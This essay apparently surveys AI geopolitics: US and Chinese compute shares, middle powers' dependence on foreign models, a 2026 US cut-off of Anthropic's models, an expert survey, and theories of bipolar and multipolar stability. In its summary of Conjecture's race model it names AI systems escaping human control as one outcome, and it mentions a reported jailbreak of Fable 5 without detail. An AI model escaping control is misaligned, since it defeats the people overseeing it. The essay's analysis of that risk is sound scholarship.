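Chip production is the best evidence for this reading. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Memory is the main constraint at first. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because its chips provide less compute per unit of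 memory.

Chinese data centres show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, after two buildings opened between May and August 2026. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

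Some writers expect the United States to pull further ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what would follow if it acquired AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country. A small initial lead could grow much larger, and foreign governments might be extremely alarmed. The paper therefore looks at ways for the United States to reassure them, including writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that AI models follow. A scenario with only one power would centre on how that power behaves and whether others believe its promises.

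However, the US lead in chips depends partly on US policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that Huawei cannot close the gap, since even a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. But it also calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. A scenario with one power therefore has to assume that Washington keeps its export controls for years and that Chinese firms do not get around them.

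China's models are also much closer to America's than its chips are. *US vs China* cites the AI Index's finding that the best US and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The measure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between models' answers, so it may miss differences in long or difficult work.

China's open-weight models affect how much the US lead matters, because anyone can download them. Washington can stop a US company from serving customers in Jakarta, but those customers could still run any Chinese model they had already downloaded. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese open-weight models that need little compute are gaining users, and Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. Hugging Face, which hosts open models,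 thinks the world's AI ecosystem could come to centre on China.

Beijing cannot take those copies back either, so they weaken American control over other countries without giving China the same control. They also need chips to run, and the United States has most of the chips. Chinese open-weight models therefore seriously weaken the one-power reading if power in AI means being able to deny others a good model, but much less if it means running the most AI systems at once, for example to automate research. *AI 2027* and similar scenarios depend mainly on automated research, so the one-power reading would suit them if China's part depended on compute alone, but in *AI 2027* it depends on more than that.

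### How a lead could grow

In many technologies, countries that started late have caught up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that this would not happen if AI progress were rapid and no international agreement stopped the development of dangerous systems. Its argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over the main bottlenecks in AI research. A country's strategic capabilities then depend above all on how good its best AI is at improving AI.
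2. The country with the best AI improves its systems fastest, so its lead widens.
3. At some point it can turn the lead into overwhelming military power and a decisive strategic advantage, which allows it to get its way against all others indefinitely.
4. Superpowers foresee this and race to artificial superintelligence.
5. A superpower that is falling behind may decide that it has one last chance to stop the leader, and attack. This is more likely if AI progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide how far it has got.
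6. The race ends with one superpower permanently dominant, with a war between major powers, or with AI systems that escape human control, which could cause human extinction.

Middle powers have little influence over any of this. To be secure, they need a superpower to win the race without a devastating war, keep control of its AI and then respect their sovereignty, which nobody could force it to do. The paper calls allying with one superpower and hoping for this result the "Vassal's Wager".

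The model includes two partial exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably replace them within "a handful of years". A fast race might end before then. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. But it would be unclear what would trigger an attack, and the threat could not be carried out in stages, so the paper describes it as a very shaky deterrent.

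Most of the result depends on the second step, which needs more than automated research. Suppose the leader's AI is twice as good at research as the follower's, and both double in ability every six months. A year later, the leader's AI is still twice as good and the follower is still six months behind. Now suppose the better AI also improves faster, doubling in ability every three months. After a year, the leader's AI is eight times as good as the follower's, and the follower would need eighteen months at its own pace to match it. The lead widens this way only if the better AI keeps speeding up its own improvement and no shortage of chips or good ideas slows it down.

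The follower must also be unable to copy the leader. Stolen model weights, published research and open-weight models shorten a lead, and a company that sells access to its model lets competitors study it. Secrecy would help protect the lead, but in Conjecture's model it also affects whether the followers attack.

The third step assumes that skill at AI research turns into weapons before rivals can respond. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who shared this belief. He thought that a lead of only months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. But better AI does not immediately produce factories, missiles or trained soldiers. The longer those take, the more time other states have to react, including those without frontier AI.

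The model sorts states into superpowers and middle powers but does not require exactly two superpowers. That number comes from data on compute and AI models, and the argument would work much the same way with three. The paper offers no detailed forecast for a world where AI progress levels off before any country gains a decisive advantage, but it still predicts that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in superpowers automated much of the middle powers' economies.

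### Dependence on foreign models

The argument that middle powers depend on the leaders does not have to assume superintelligence. Winter-Levy and Leicht made it in February 2026 about AI middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which they say are in a "strategic trap". These countries can use frontier AI only as long as policymakers in Washington and Beijing permit it. They face job losses and cybercrime whether or not they share in AI's benefits, and they lack the means to influence how it develops.

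Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that dependence on AI differs from dependence on oil or weapons because a country cannot stockpile AI. Each request to a frontier model goes through infrastructure that a few US companies control, and the US government can restrict those companies through export controls or sanctions. Running a foreign model in a domestic data centre helps only temporarily, because the model soon falls behind without updates and the chips still come from supply chains under US control. The leaders' advantage also compounds because more compute leads to better models, which bring in more users and revenue to pay for more compute.

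Winter-Levy and Leicht see three realistic ways to keep access. The first is to ally closely with one leading country, as the United Kingdom seems to be doing, which works until that country's goodwill runs out. The second is to hedge, as Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia come closest to doing, but this depends on markets staying open. The third is to build frontier capability at home. France says it is doing this, but according to the essay it is short of energy, compute and talent.

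The Carnegie researchers begin their article with an order that showed how suddenly access could disappear. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred every foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, though its other models stayed available.

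The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic believed the concern was about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor software flaws that other public models could find. Researchers at Amazon had reported the jailbreak, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

Two days later the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on particular models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, also spoke to Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, who said that everyone had known about the dependence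 but had "never quite felt" it.

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

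The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attached. Anthropic had to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. Fable came back worldwide on 1 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

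Washington's reversal was incomplete for Mythos, which at first returned only to selected US-based organisations with government approval. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) says the EU was still negotiating for access at the start of July, about a week after it and several European governments had joined Pax Silica. Joining this American supply-chain grouping evidently did not guarantee them access to the strongest American model.

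The episode is good evidence that the US government can cut off its allies without warning, but weaker evidence that doing so gives it much power over them. The Fable ban lasted less than three weeks, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and American users lost the same access. Winter-Levy and Leicht had expected an early cut-off to do limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces yet relied on frontier AI. They expect cut-offs to do more damage as more of them come to rely on it.

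China did nothing comparable, so the episode fits a world with only one AI power equally well. The point about stockpiling also needs qualifying, because a government can download a Chinese open-weight model and keep using it on its own chips whatever the US government decides, although the model will become outdated.

Critics of the order expect it to reduce dependence on the United States in the long run. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares it to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, made when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. They sent foreign customers looking for alternatives to American technology, and the distrust lasted for years. Some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. *Dependence Day?*, from France's advisory council on AI (Conseil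 de l'IA et du numérique), is gloomier about the outlook for middle powers. It suggests that AI may be changing from a commodity that everyone can soon buy cheaply into a scarce resource controlled by a few.

Both could be right, since an access order takes effect within hours and new infrastructure takes years. The European Commission's June 2026 plan aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and Nolan notes that the Commission has not yet confirmed how it will pay for the wider package of about €422 billion. If frontier AI advances as fast as Conjecture assumes in its model, the plan will probably come too late to change Europe's position. If progress is slower, there is time for the distrust Kerry describes to lead to real alternatives.

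### What experts expect

Foreign-policy experts are split on whether the concentration will last. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a CFR survey with 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from 0, where only two or three actors can build frontier AI, to 100, where dozens can. Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion. The answers clustered towards the two ends, and only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60.

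CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from a network of foreign-policy institutes, and does not present them as a representative sample. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America. Many more considered themselves familiar with international relations (73 percent) than with technical developments in AI (39 percent).

The share of respondents who expected concentration fell with age, from 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 to 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 or older. The oldest group was also the largest, and it produced the overall majority for diffusion. About 57 percent of the two younger groups combined expected concentration.

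The question was about "actors", which could be companies as well as states, so three laboratories in California would count as extreme concentration, and so would one project each in the United States and China. Nearly all of the survey period came before the order against Anthropic, so we can learn little from the answers about how it changed opinions.

Brandt and Segal also asked what would change the respondents' forecasts. More than 60 percent thought nationalising a frontier laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate capabilities, and 53 percent thought the same of a US–China conflict. More than 65 percent thought a major open release of a frontier model, or a compute coalition of poorer countries, would spread them. Although most respondents expected capabilities to spread, the largest group thought binding international rules would most likely start with an agreement between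 Washington and Beijing.

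## The case for counting more centres of power

Those who want more countries in AI scenarios mostly accept the figures on compute and investment, but they dispute that a country's share of the industry shows how much power it has over the outcome.

### Strength in one field

The argument goes back to *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Waltz's school, the realists, tended to assume that the strongest states could get their way on most subjects. Keohane and Nye described an opposite extreme, "complex interdependence", in which many kinds of actor deal with one another, no subject automatically outranks the rest, and force is of little use. Under these conditions, each field has its own ranking of states. A country may be strong in oil but weak in banking, and it can't easily use its strength in oil to get its way in banking.

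Looking back in 2009, Keohane wrote that neither model fully described world politics, and that how well each one fit varied by region and field. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin similarly doubted that power in one field carries over to others.

A country's military power sometimes helps it gain influence in other areas, such as chips. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian institute oiip, explains that Washington can still restrict ASML's sales to China because the machines contain American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its security.

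Keohane and Nye also distinguished sensitivity, the harm a cut-off does at first, from vulnerability, the harm that remains once a country has adjusted. Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. That response reduced Japan's leverage and showed that South Korea, though sensitive to the restriction, was less vulnerable than it had seemed.

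### Hubs and who controls them

Keohane and Nye expected lopsided economic networks to even out over time. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many have become more lopsided. Newcomers gain most by connecting to the best-connected members, so a few hubs gain still more connections. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT, a messaging service for banks. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and few banks could do without it. Its founders wanted quicker, safer messages, but SWIFT became a hub that governments could use against one another.

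Farrell and Newman identify two ways a government can exploit a network hub. Through the "panopticon effect", it learns what passes through the hub. Through the "chokepoint effect", it cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. A government with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that allow it to order these actions. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States and its allies could use both effects on SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for making companies shut other states out.

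Both effects have counterparts in AI. A company that runs a model in its own data centres can see what customers ask the model, and its home government may be able to demand the records. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models was a chokepoint effect. A model that users have downloaded and run themselves gives its developer neither kind of power. Chips fall in between, because a seller can refuse to supply more of them but doesn't normally see what buyers run on the ones they already have.

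The theory allows for more than two powers, but not many more. Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States and a couple of others, notably the EU and increasingly China, could benefit from hubs, while other states might at least cause disruption. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, applies the same theory to compute and puts only the United States and China in the top tier. India, the EU, Britain, Israel and several Gulf states are in the tier below; they have money and ambition but lack the most important parts of the technology.

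### What would count as power in each layer

Analysts often describe AI as a stack of layers, each of which depends on others. If power in one layer does not carry over to the rest, each layer could have its own leading states. But a state can have a large share of a layer without having power over it.

| Layer | What would count as power | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stopping supplies that a frontier developer can't replace for years | A large share of a part that others could soon make |
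| Energy and capital | Setting terms because developers can't find enough electricity or money elsewhere | Hosting a data centre whose foreign owner decides how to use it |
| Models | Denying others a good model, or offering one that frees them from the leaders | A national model no better than a free one |
| Rules | Making developers change how they build or test models, because they won't give up the market | A law that companies satisfy by withholding a few features locally |
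| Adoption | Moving many users to another supplier, at real cost to the first | Many users with nowhere else to go |

A detailed look at each layer of the AI stack shows that more countries have a role. Liu points out that China is the largest source of raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon it uses. This would give the two countries power over China only if China could not soon find or build other purifiers. An essay from the Bennett School (2026), the Cambridge public-policy school where Liu works, says that few parts of the AI stack leave a country with no options, although governments would need to prepare more than they do now to reduce the risk. Having these options makes a country less vulnerable to threats to cut off its supply.

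Of the possible sources of power over AI, adoption is the most widely spread among countries. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, India is OpenAI's second-largest market, with about 100 million users. These users could put pressure on OpenAI only if the Indian government, or a cheaper competitor, could move a large share of them to other services at once.

Power over rules also comes from market size. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reaches foreign companies because they want European customers. Two researchers who examined whether AI has only two powers argue that any sufficiently large group of countries could do the same, even if they were not neighbours, provided that it could stop its members from defecting.

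### Patents and market value in 2020

*Is There an AI Cold War?* (Bryson and Malikova, 2021) replaces a misleading chart with a comparison whose criteria readers can check. The chart grouped all of Asia's large platform companies under the label "China", which made China look about as strong as the United States. Versions of it had appeared at policy conferences, and twenty Dutch ambassadors had seen it.

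The analysis covered every company that had registered at least two patents in 2019 with the World Intellectual Property Organization in category G06N, which includes many AI technologies but not all. It credited subsidiaries' patents to the parent company, so DeepMind's went to Alphabet in the United States. It used each listed company's market value on 10 September 2020 and sorted the companies into four regions: the United States, China, the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours, without Britain or Switzerland) and the rest of the world.

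Europe roughly matched China in patents. On both measures, the rest of the world was well ahead of Europe and China combined, and the United States was well ahead of all three combined. Bryson and Malikova concluded that talk of a cold war had exaggerated China's strength and understated everyone else's.

Like the compute figures, their data are better evidence for a world with one power than for a world with many. The "rest of the world" was a category for comparison, with no government that could use its combined strength. The two researchers stress that their measures also have gaps. Many firms prefer secrecy to patents, and market value reflects investors' moods and national listing rules. Huawei is not publicly listed, so China's figures included its patents but not its value.

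The data also predate the boom in large language models. A patent count from 2019 does not reflect the Chinese open-weight models that now compete closely with American ones. The study mainly shows how weak the evidence for two equal AI powers was when the phrase "AI cold war" was spreading.

Bryson and Malikova also asked who gained from the phrase. They noticed it spreading in late 2020, just before the EU proposed new laws for digital companies, and wondered whether some of the people repeating it wanted to disrupt regulation. They did not claim to have proved this, and accepted that many people who used it were sincerely concerned about security.

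### Later objections to the race

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications that use the term “AI Cold War”, along with major policy documents, and traces the term to an October 2018 *Wired* article. Critics in the literature say the narrative exaggerates the Chinese threat, serves technology firms and defence contractors that want light regulation and public money, and pushes other countries to choose sides. Some cite the “bomber gap” and “missile gap” of the first Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

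He and Heeks's review is a good guide to the argument, but it adds little evidence on how capabilities are distributed. Its main figures for the claim that two powers are too few come from Bryson and Malikova. He and Heeks also find little research on how poorer countries see the supposed cold war, so critics who object to excluding those countries have often left out their views.

Liu, who writes for the Bennett School's AIxGEO project, goes further than most and calls power in AI "structural, specific, and profoundly decentralised". "Specific" is easier to defend than "decentralised", because ASML and Taiwan's TSMC dominate their steps of chip production, leaving control of those steps highly centralised. Such firms are based in different countries, so power is spread among a handful of states and most have none. Liu hopes smaller states will form coalitions to combine their specialities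 and bargain together.

Späth makes a narrower objection, that there are two contests rather than one race in which all countries move at different speeds. The United States and China compete to be first at the frontier, which may give the winner a decisive advantage. Everyone else should choose which kinds of dependence to accept, and on what terms. Späth argues that no state outside the leading pair can secure every layer of the AI stack for itself, but that most don't need to, because open models have been catching up with the best closed ones within three to six months.

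In a paper on military spending and AI for the British institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) splits the competition into three races: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Bego thinks the second and third may matter more in future, especially if investors lose patience with the cost of the first. Military spending could help smaller industries grow, as it once helped Silicon Valley, and fear of dependence gives governments a reason to buy from them. Bego calls these projections speculative.

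Rejecting the idea of an AI race doesn't require counting more than two powers. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, denies that AI has a single finish line but still calls the United States and China the world's two AI superpowers.

### Whether the framing creates the blocs

Some critics reviewed by He and Heeks believe that talk of a cold war helps cause one. American officials describe AI as a contest with China and restrict exports. The Chinese government treats the restrictions as a threat and uses them to rally local governments and companies, and this response seems to confirm American fears. Each side presses other countries to join it, until there are two camps.

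The order of events fits both this account and the opposite one, in which China's progress caused both the talk and the controls. The phrase was in use by 2018, and Washington imposed its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Better evidence would come from comparing countries that depend on the two powers to a similar degree but whose leaders describe the rivalry differently. If the framing matters, countries whose leaders adopt it should cut more ties with the other side than price, quality or outside pressure can explain. He and Heeks collect claims about this effect but do not test it.

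Evidence from AI research is mixed on whether two camps are forming at all. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traces collaboration between countries' AI researchers. Britain and Germany have integrated with the United States but not with China, which fits the idea that blocs are forming. Several other European countries and advanced economies, however, have close ties to both. In Wayman's terms, these countries are intermediaries, and their disappearance would mark a world of two tight camps. Scientific papers are only one kind of tie, though, and a country's researchers may work with both sides while its government buys all its chips from one.

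Bego's paper also complicates the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it predicts nearly the opposite result from a similar cause. When governments treat AI as a security issue, they grow wary of relying on anyone, including allies, and fund their own alternatives. The June order against Anthropic's models had some of this effect in Europe and Canada. Security fears could therefore lead to two blocs if countries have to buy from one side or the other, but to more centres of power if they can afford to build their own systems or switch suppliers.

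### Companies as poles

The American political scientist Ian Bremmer would also count companies as centres of power. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), he argued that the largest technology firms exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, where they set the rules and decide who may take part. Ereli reports that several observers now use "technopolar" for an order in which a few firms have the structural influence that great powers once had.

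AI makes the claim more plausible than it was in 2021. Späth notes that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and that private firms own all the frontier models. A government that wants the best AI therefore has to deal with those firms.

The usual reply is that a company remains subject to the government where it operates. Farrell and Newman's history supports this, since businesses built the hubs for their own reasons and states later took advantage of them. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the US order even though it disagreed with it. But the same history also shows that, on the internet, Washington lacked the institutions to make companies cut other states off. Governments may also come to need companies too much to use their powers over them. Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026) raises this problem when discussing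 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which it presents as a sign of growing tension over who is in control.

A government that can stop a company cannot necessarily do the company's work. The US government could switch off a model within days, but it could not have trained one in that time. Only some governments can even stop a company. A US laboratory may look like a pole to the governments of Kenya or Portugal, which can neither command nor replace it, but it looks more like a powerful contractor to the US government. A scenario writer could reasonably treat a laboratory and its home government as separate actors in decisions about safety or secrecy, where they may disagree, and as one actor when a foreign country asks for access.

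### Using AI and building it

Defenders of the two-power model can accept much of this and still object that it concerns the wrong kind of power. India may influence how people use chatbots, and Europe how companies sell them, without either affecting who builds the first system that can automate AI research. If that system determines everything else, influence over earlier systems will matter little.

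Several critics of the two-power model concede part of it or set the question of the frontier aside. Späth treats frontier AI as the domain of the United States and China. The Chatham House paper assumes fairly steady technical progress over a short period and excludes artificial general intelligence. The market it describes, with many players, is therefore not evidence about a race like the one in *AI 2027*. Ereli treats the ability to produce AI as the real source of power, and access to AI as something that others can take away.

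The objection is weaker for the lower layers of the stack. Building models takes chips, electricity and capital, so a country that could withhold one of them would affect who reaches the frontier and when. Rules can also affect this if they govern training or testing as well as sales. Adoption has some effect too, because foreign customers help pay for the next generation of data centres. That effect is probably too slow to matter in a race that lasts a year, and a developer that loses one market may replace the revenue with sales elsewhere or new investment.

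Influence over how AI is used matters more if no AI system ever proves decisive. The contest would then continue for decades, and a country's wealth and security would depend largely on what it does with models that many others also have. Späth's advice to smaller states relies on open models staying close behind the frontier. They do so partly through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. American developers are trying to prevent distillation. If they succeed, countries that use AI without building it will have fewer alternatives when a supplier changes its terms.

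## Are two powers more stable than many?

Limiting a scenario to two powers also affects how likely war looks in it. Scholars have disagreed since 1964 about whether a world with two leading states is safer than one with several. That year, Waltz argued in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" that it is, while Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*.

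*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) separates peace, the absence of war, from stability, the survival of the same set of great powers. In this dispute "stability" can mean either, though most of the argument is about war. Deutsch and Singer combined the two, requiring that no state become dominant, that most states survive and that large wars not happen. The Cold War order ended without a great-power war, so it passed the test of peace but not the test of survival.

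### Waltz's case for two

Waltz developed the argument in *Theory of International Politics* and restated it briefly in 1988, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. It begins with a system of five great powers, in which each has to win allies, keep them and worry that they will change sides. Because the allies are nearly equal, losing one could be fatal, and in a crisis the weaker or more reckless partner tends to decide what the whole side does. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because its ally's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

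When there are only two superpowers, each can refuse to support an ally at little risk to itself. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, they hoped that acting first would force the United States to back them. Washington instead opposed the attack and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. The risk was small because Britain and France needed American protection far more than the United States needed theirs.

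Waltz's second reason is that two powers always know where the danger lies. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain dismissed the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among distant people about whom his country knew nothing. President Truman could not dismiss the invasion of Korea that way in 1950, because anything that affected one superpower concerned the other. With several powers, it is less clear who should respond, and an aggressor can hope that its opponents won't unite, as German leaders hoped before both world wars. Waltz added in 2000 that uncertainty about states' relative strength multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength of a coalition is hard to estimate.

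A third reason is economic. Great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and larger states find more of what they need at home. The United States and the Soviet Union had few economic ties, which gave them fewer reasons for dispute.

The drawback of a two-power world is overreaction, because each superpower treats the other's gain as its own loss and responds to everything. Waltz thought this a lesser evil than miscalculation. At worst, overreaction leads to spending on unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars, whereas miscalculation can let events escalate until the great powers are fighting. He even found the absence of crises more worrying than their presence, since a crisis means that somebody is resisting a change.

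That judgement depends on whose safety counts. The limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, most of them citizens of neither superpower.

### The arithmetic of attention

Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rose above two. One reason is that opponents on one question become partners on another, so lasting hatreds are less likely to form. The other is that governments have limited attention. N powers form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and a government that watches all its rivals equally gives each 1/(N−1) of its attention.

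They supposed that a government must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it drifts towards war. If the minimum were 30 percent, a government with two rivals could come into conflict with either, because each gets half its attention. A government with four rivals gives each only a quarter, so it could not reach the minimum with any of them unless it neglected the others. Divided attention also slows arms races, since no government responds fully to one rival's buildup.

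The same count of pairs can support the opposite conclusion. Motin, citing Ronald Yalem, points out that three powers have three relationships that could end in war, while two powers have only one. With more powers, there are therefore more possible wars but less attention to each. A simple calculation, with the risk in a two-power world set at 1, shows which effect is larger under two assumptions.

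| Actors | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total risk if war needs one attentive side | Total risk if war needs two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

The fourth column multiplies the number of pairs by the share of attention, and the fifth multiplies it by the square of that share. The fifth column suits an arms race better, because an arms race takes two governments reacting to each other. Deutsch and Singer mainly had arms races in mind. A surprise attack takes only one government, so the fourth column suits it better. On these assumptions, extra powers would calm an arms race but increase the danger of a surprise attack.

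However, governments rarely divide their attention evenly. France in 1912 watched Germany far more closely than it watched Japan. If each power focuses on one main enemy, a world with five powers may have several rivalries as intense as the one between two superpowers.

Deutsch and Singer also limited their claim in two ways. In a footnote, they say that they did not consider radical changes in weapons. And they thought that even systems of many powers eventually destroy themselves, though more slowly than a world of two tight blocs, so a move towards more powers in the 1960s might buy time to find a better basis for world order.

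Wayman later argued that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Waltz was mostly describing two dominant states, and Deutsch and Singer were mostly criticising two closed camps, so both sides could be right. They did disagree about whether a government should concentrate its attention, as Waltz thought, or spread it, as Deutsch and Singer thought.

### Being dragged in and standing aside

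Waltz's account of alliances is incomplete, because close allies do not always follow one another into war. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, observe that his theory predicts only that states in a multipolar world will make one of two opposite mistakes. They may chain themselves to a reckless ally, as the European powers did in 1914. Or they may each leave the fighting to others (buck-passing), as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s while Germany rearmed.

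To predict which mistake states will make, they add a variable from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma: whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attack seems stronger, an ally could fall within weeks, so its partners have to join at once. If defence seems stronger, they can wait while others wear the aggressor down. According to a summary from E-International Relations, a hawkish ally exploits the first situation by behaving recklessly, because it knows its partner will have to fight in any war. The partner follows reluctantly.

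Whether governments back their allies depends on what their leaders believe, even when those beliefs are wrong. Most European general staffs in 1914 thought that attack had the advantage, but trench warfare soon proved them wrong. In AI, the equivalent belief is that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate all the others. Governments that believe this would have to back an ally at once, because they might not get another chance. Governments that expect AI to spread gradually would be more tempted to leave others to restrain the leading country.

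In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, Richey (2020) applies the theory to America's allies in Asia and expects US–China rivalry to leave them less room to hedge. Even in a world with two leading powers, allies could then drag those powers into war, if the powers needed them as much as Germany needed Austria-Hungary.

### Three powers, unequal powers and one power

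"Many" covers very different worlds, and three powers may be a special case. Motin sets out the arguments on both sides. Some theorists think three is safe. If A, B and C are equal and A tries to absorb B, C must help B, because C could never match A afterwards. A should foresee this and not attack. Two powers lack this protection because there is no third power to restore the balance if one of them weakens.

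Randall Schweller and others expect a system of three powers to be the most violent arrangement. Any two of them together can crush the third, so cooperation between any two threatens the survival of the other. A power under attack has only one possible ally, which may refuse to help. According to Motin, a three-power system has the tension of a two-power system but lacks the flexible alliances of a five-power system.

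In his example, A has nine points of power, B has six and C has three, and the winners divide the loser's points roughly in proportion to their own strength.

| Who allies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A and B defeat C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| A and C defeat B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

C does best by joining B, and even then it ends up with half of B's strength. Motin concludes that the two weaker powers will usually ally against the strongest, and uses this to explain why Russia supports China and not the United States.

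Motin tests the theory on three old systems: the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD and the rival Chinese dynasties of the sixth century. In nine wars that threatened the survival of a great power, the second-strongest state attacked first seven times, the strongest twice and the weakest never. Motin argues that the second-strongest state hopes to take the leader's place and knows that the weakest is unlikely to help the leader.

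If this applies to AI, the runner-up would be the most dangerous state, and a weak third power might make it bolder. But the reasoning depends on the third power having no settled loyalties. If Japan or a united Europe became the third AI power, China could hardly count on it to stand aside.

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that inequality among the great powers matters more than their exact number. He ranks bipolar systems as the most peaceful, followed by balanced multipolar systems and then unbalanced multipolar systems, in which one of three or more powers has a chance of dominating the rest. The strongest state is tempted to try, and the others are frightened enough to take risks to stop it.

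The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so adding one or two builders with a few percent each would produce an unbalanced multipolar world. The hope that more AI powers will bring a stable balance depends on those powers being similar in strength.

A single power does not guarantee peace either. In "Unrest Assured" (2011), Monteiro pointed out that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. With one dominant state, there can be no war between great powers. But small states that fall out with it have no rival superpower to protect them, so they have reason to arm or resist, and little stops the dominant state from attacking them. If one country wins the AI race, it might likewise face no equal and still fight often.

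### What the record of wars can prove

Statistical tests have not settled the dispute. In 1972 David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how concentrated power was among the major states with how much war followed, from 1820 to 1965. More concentrated power went with less war in the twentieth century, as Waltz would expect, but with more war in the nineteenth. Both schools assume that spreading power makes outcomes harder to predict, but they disagree about whether uncertainty makes governments cautious or careless. The results suggest that it may have made them cautious in the nineteenth century and careless in the twentieth.

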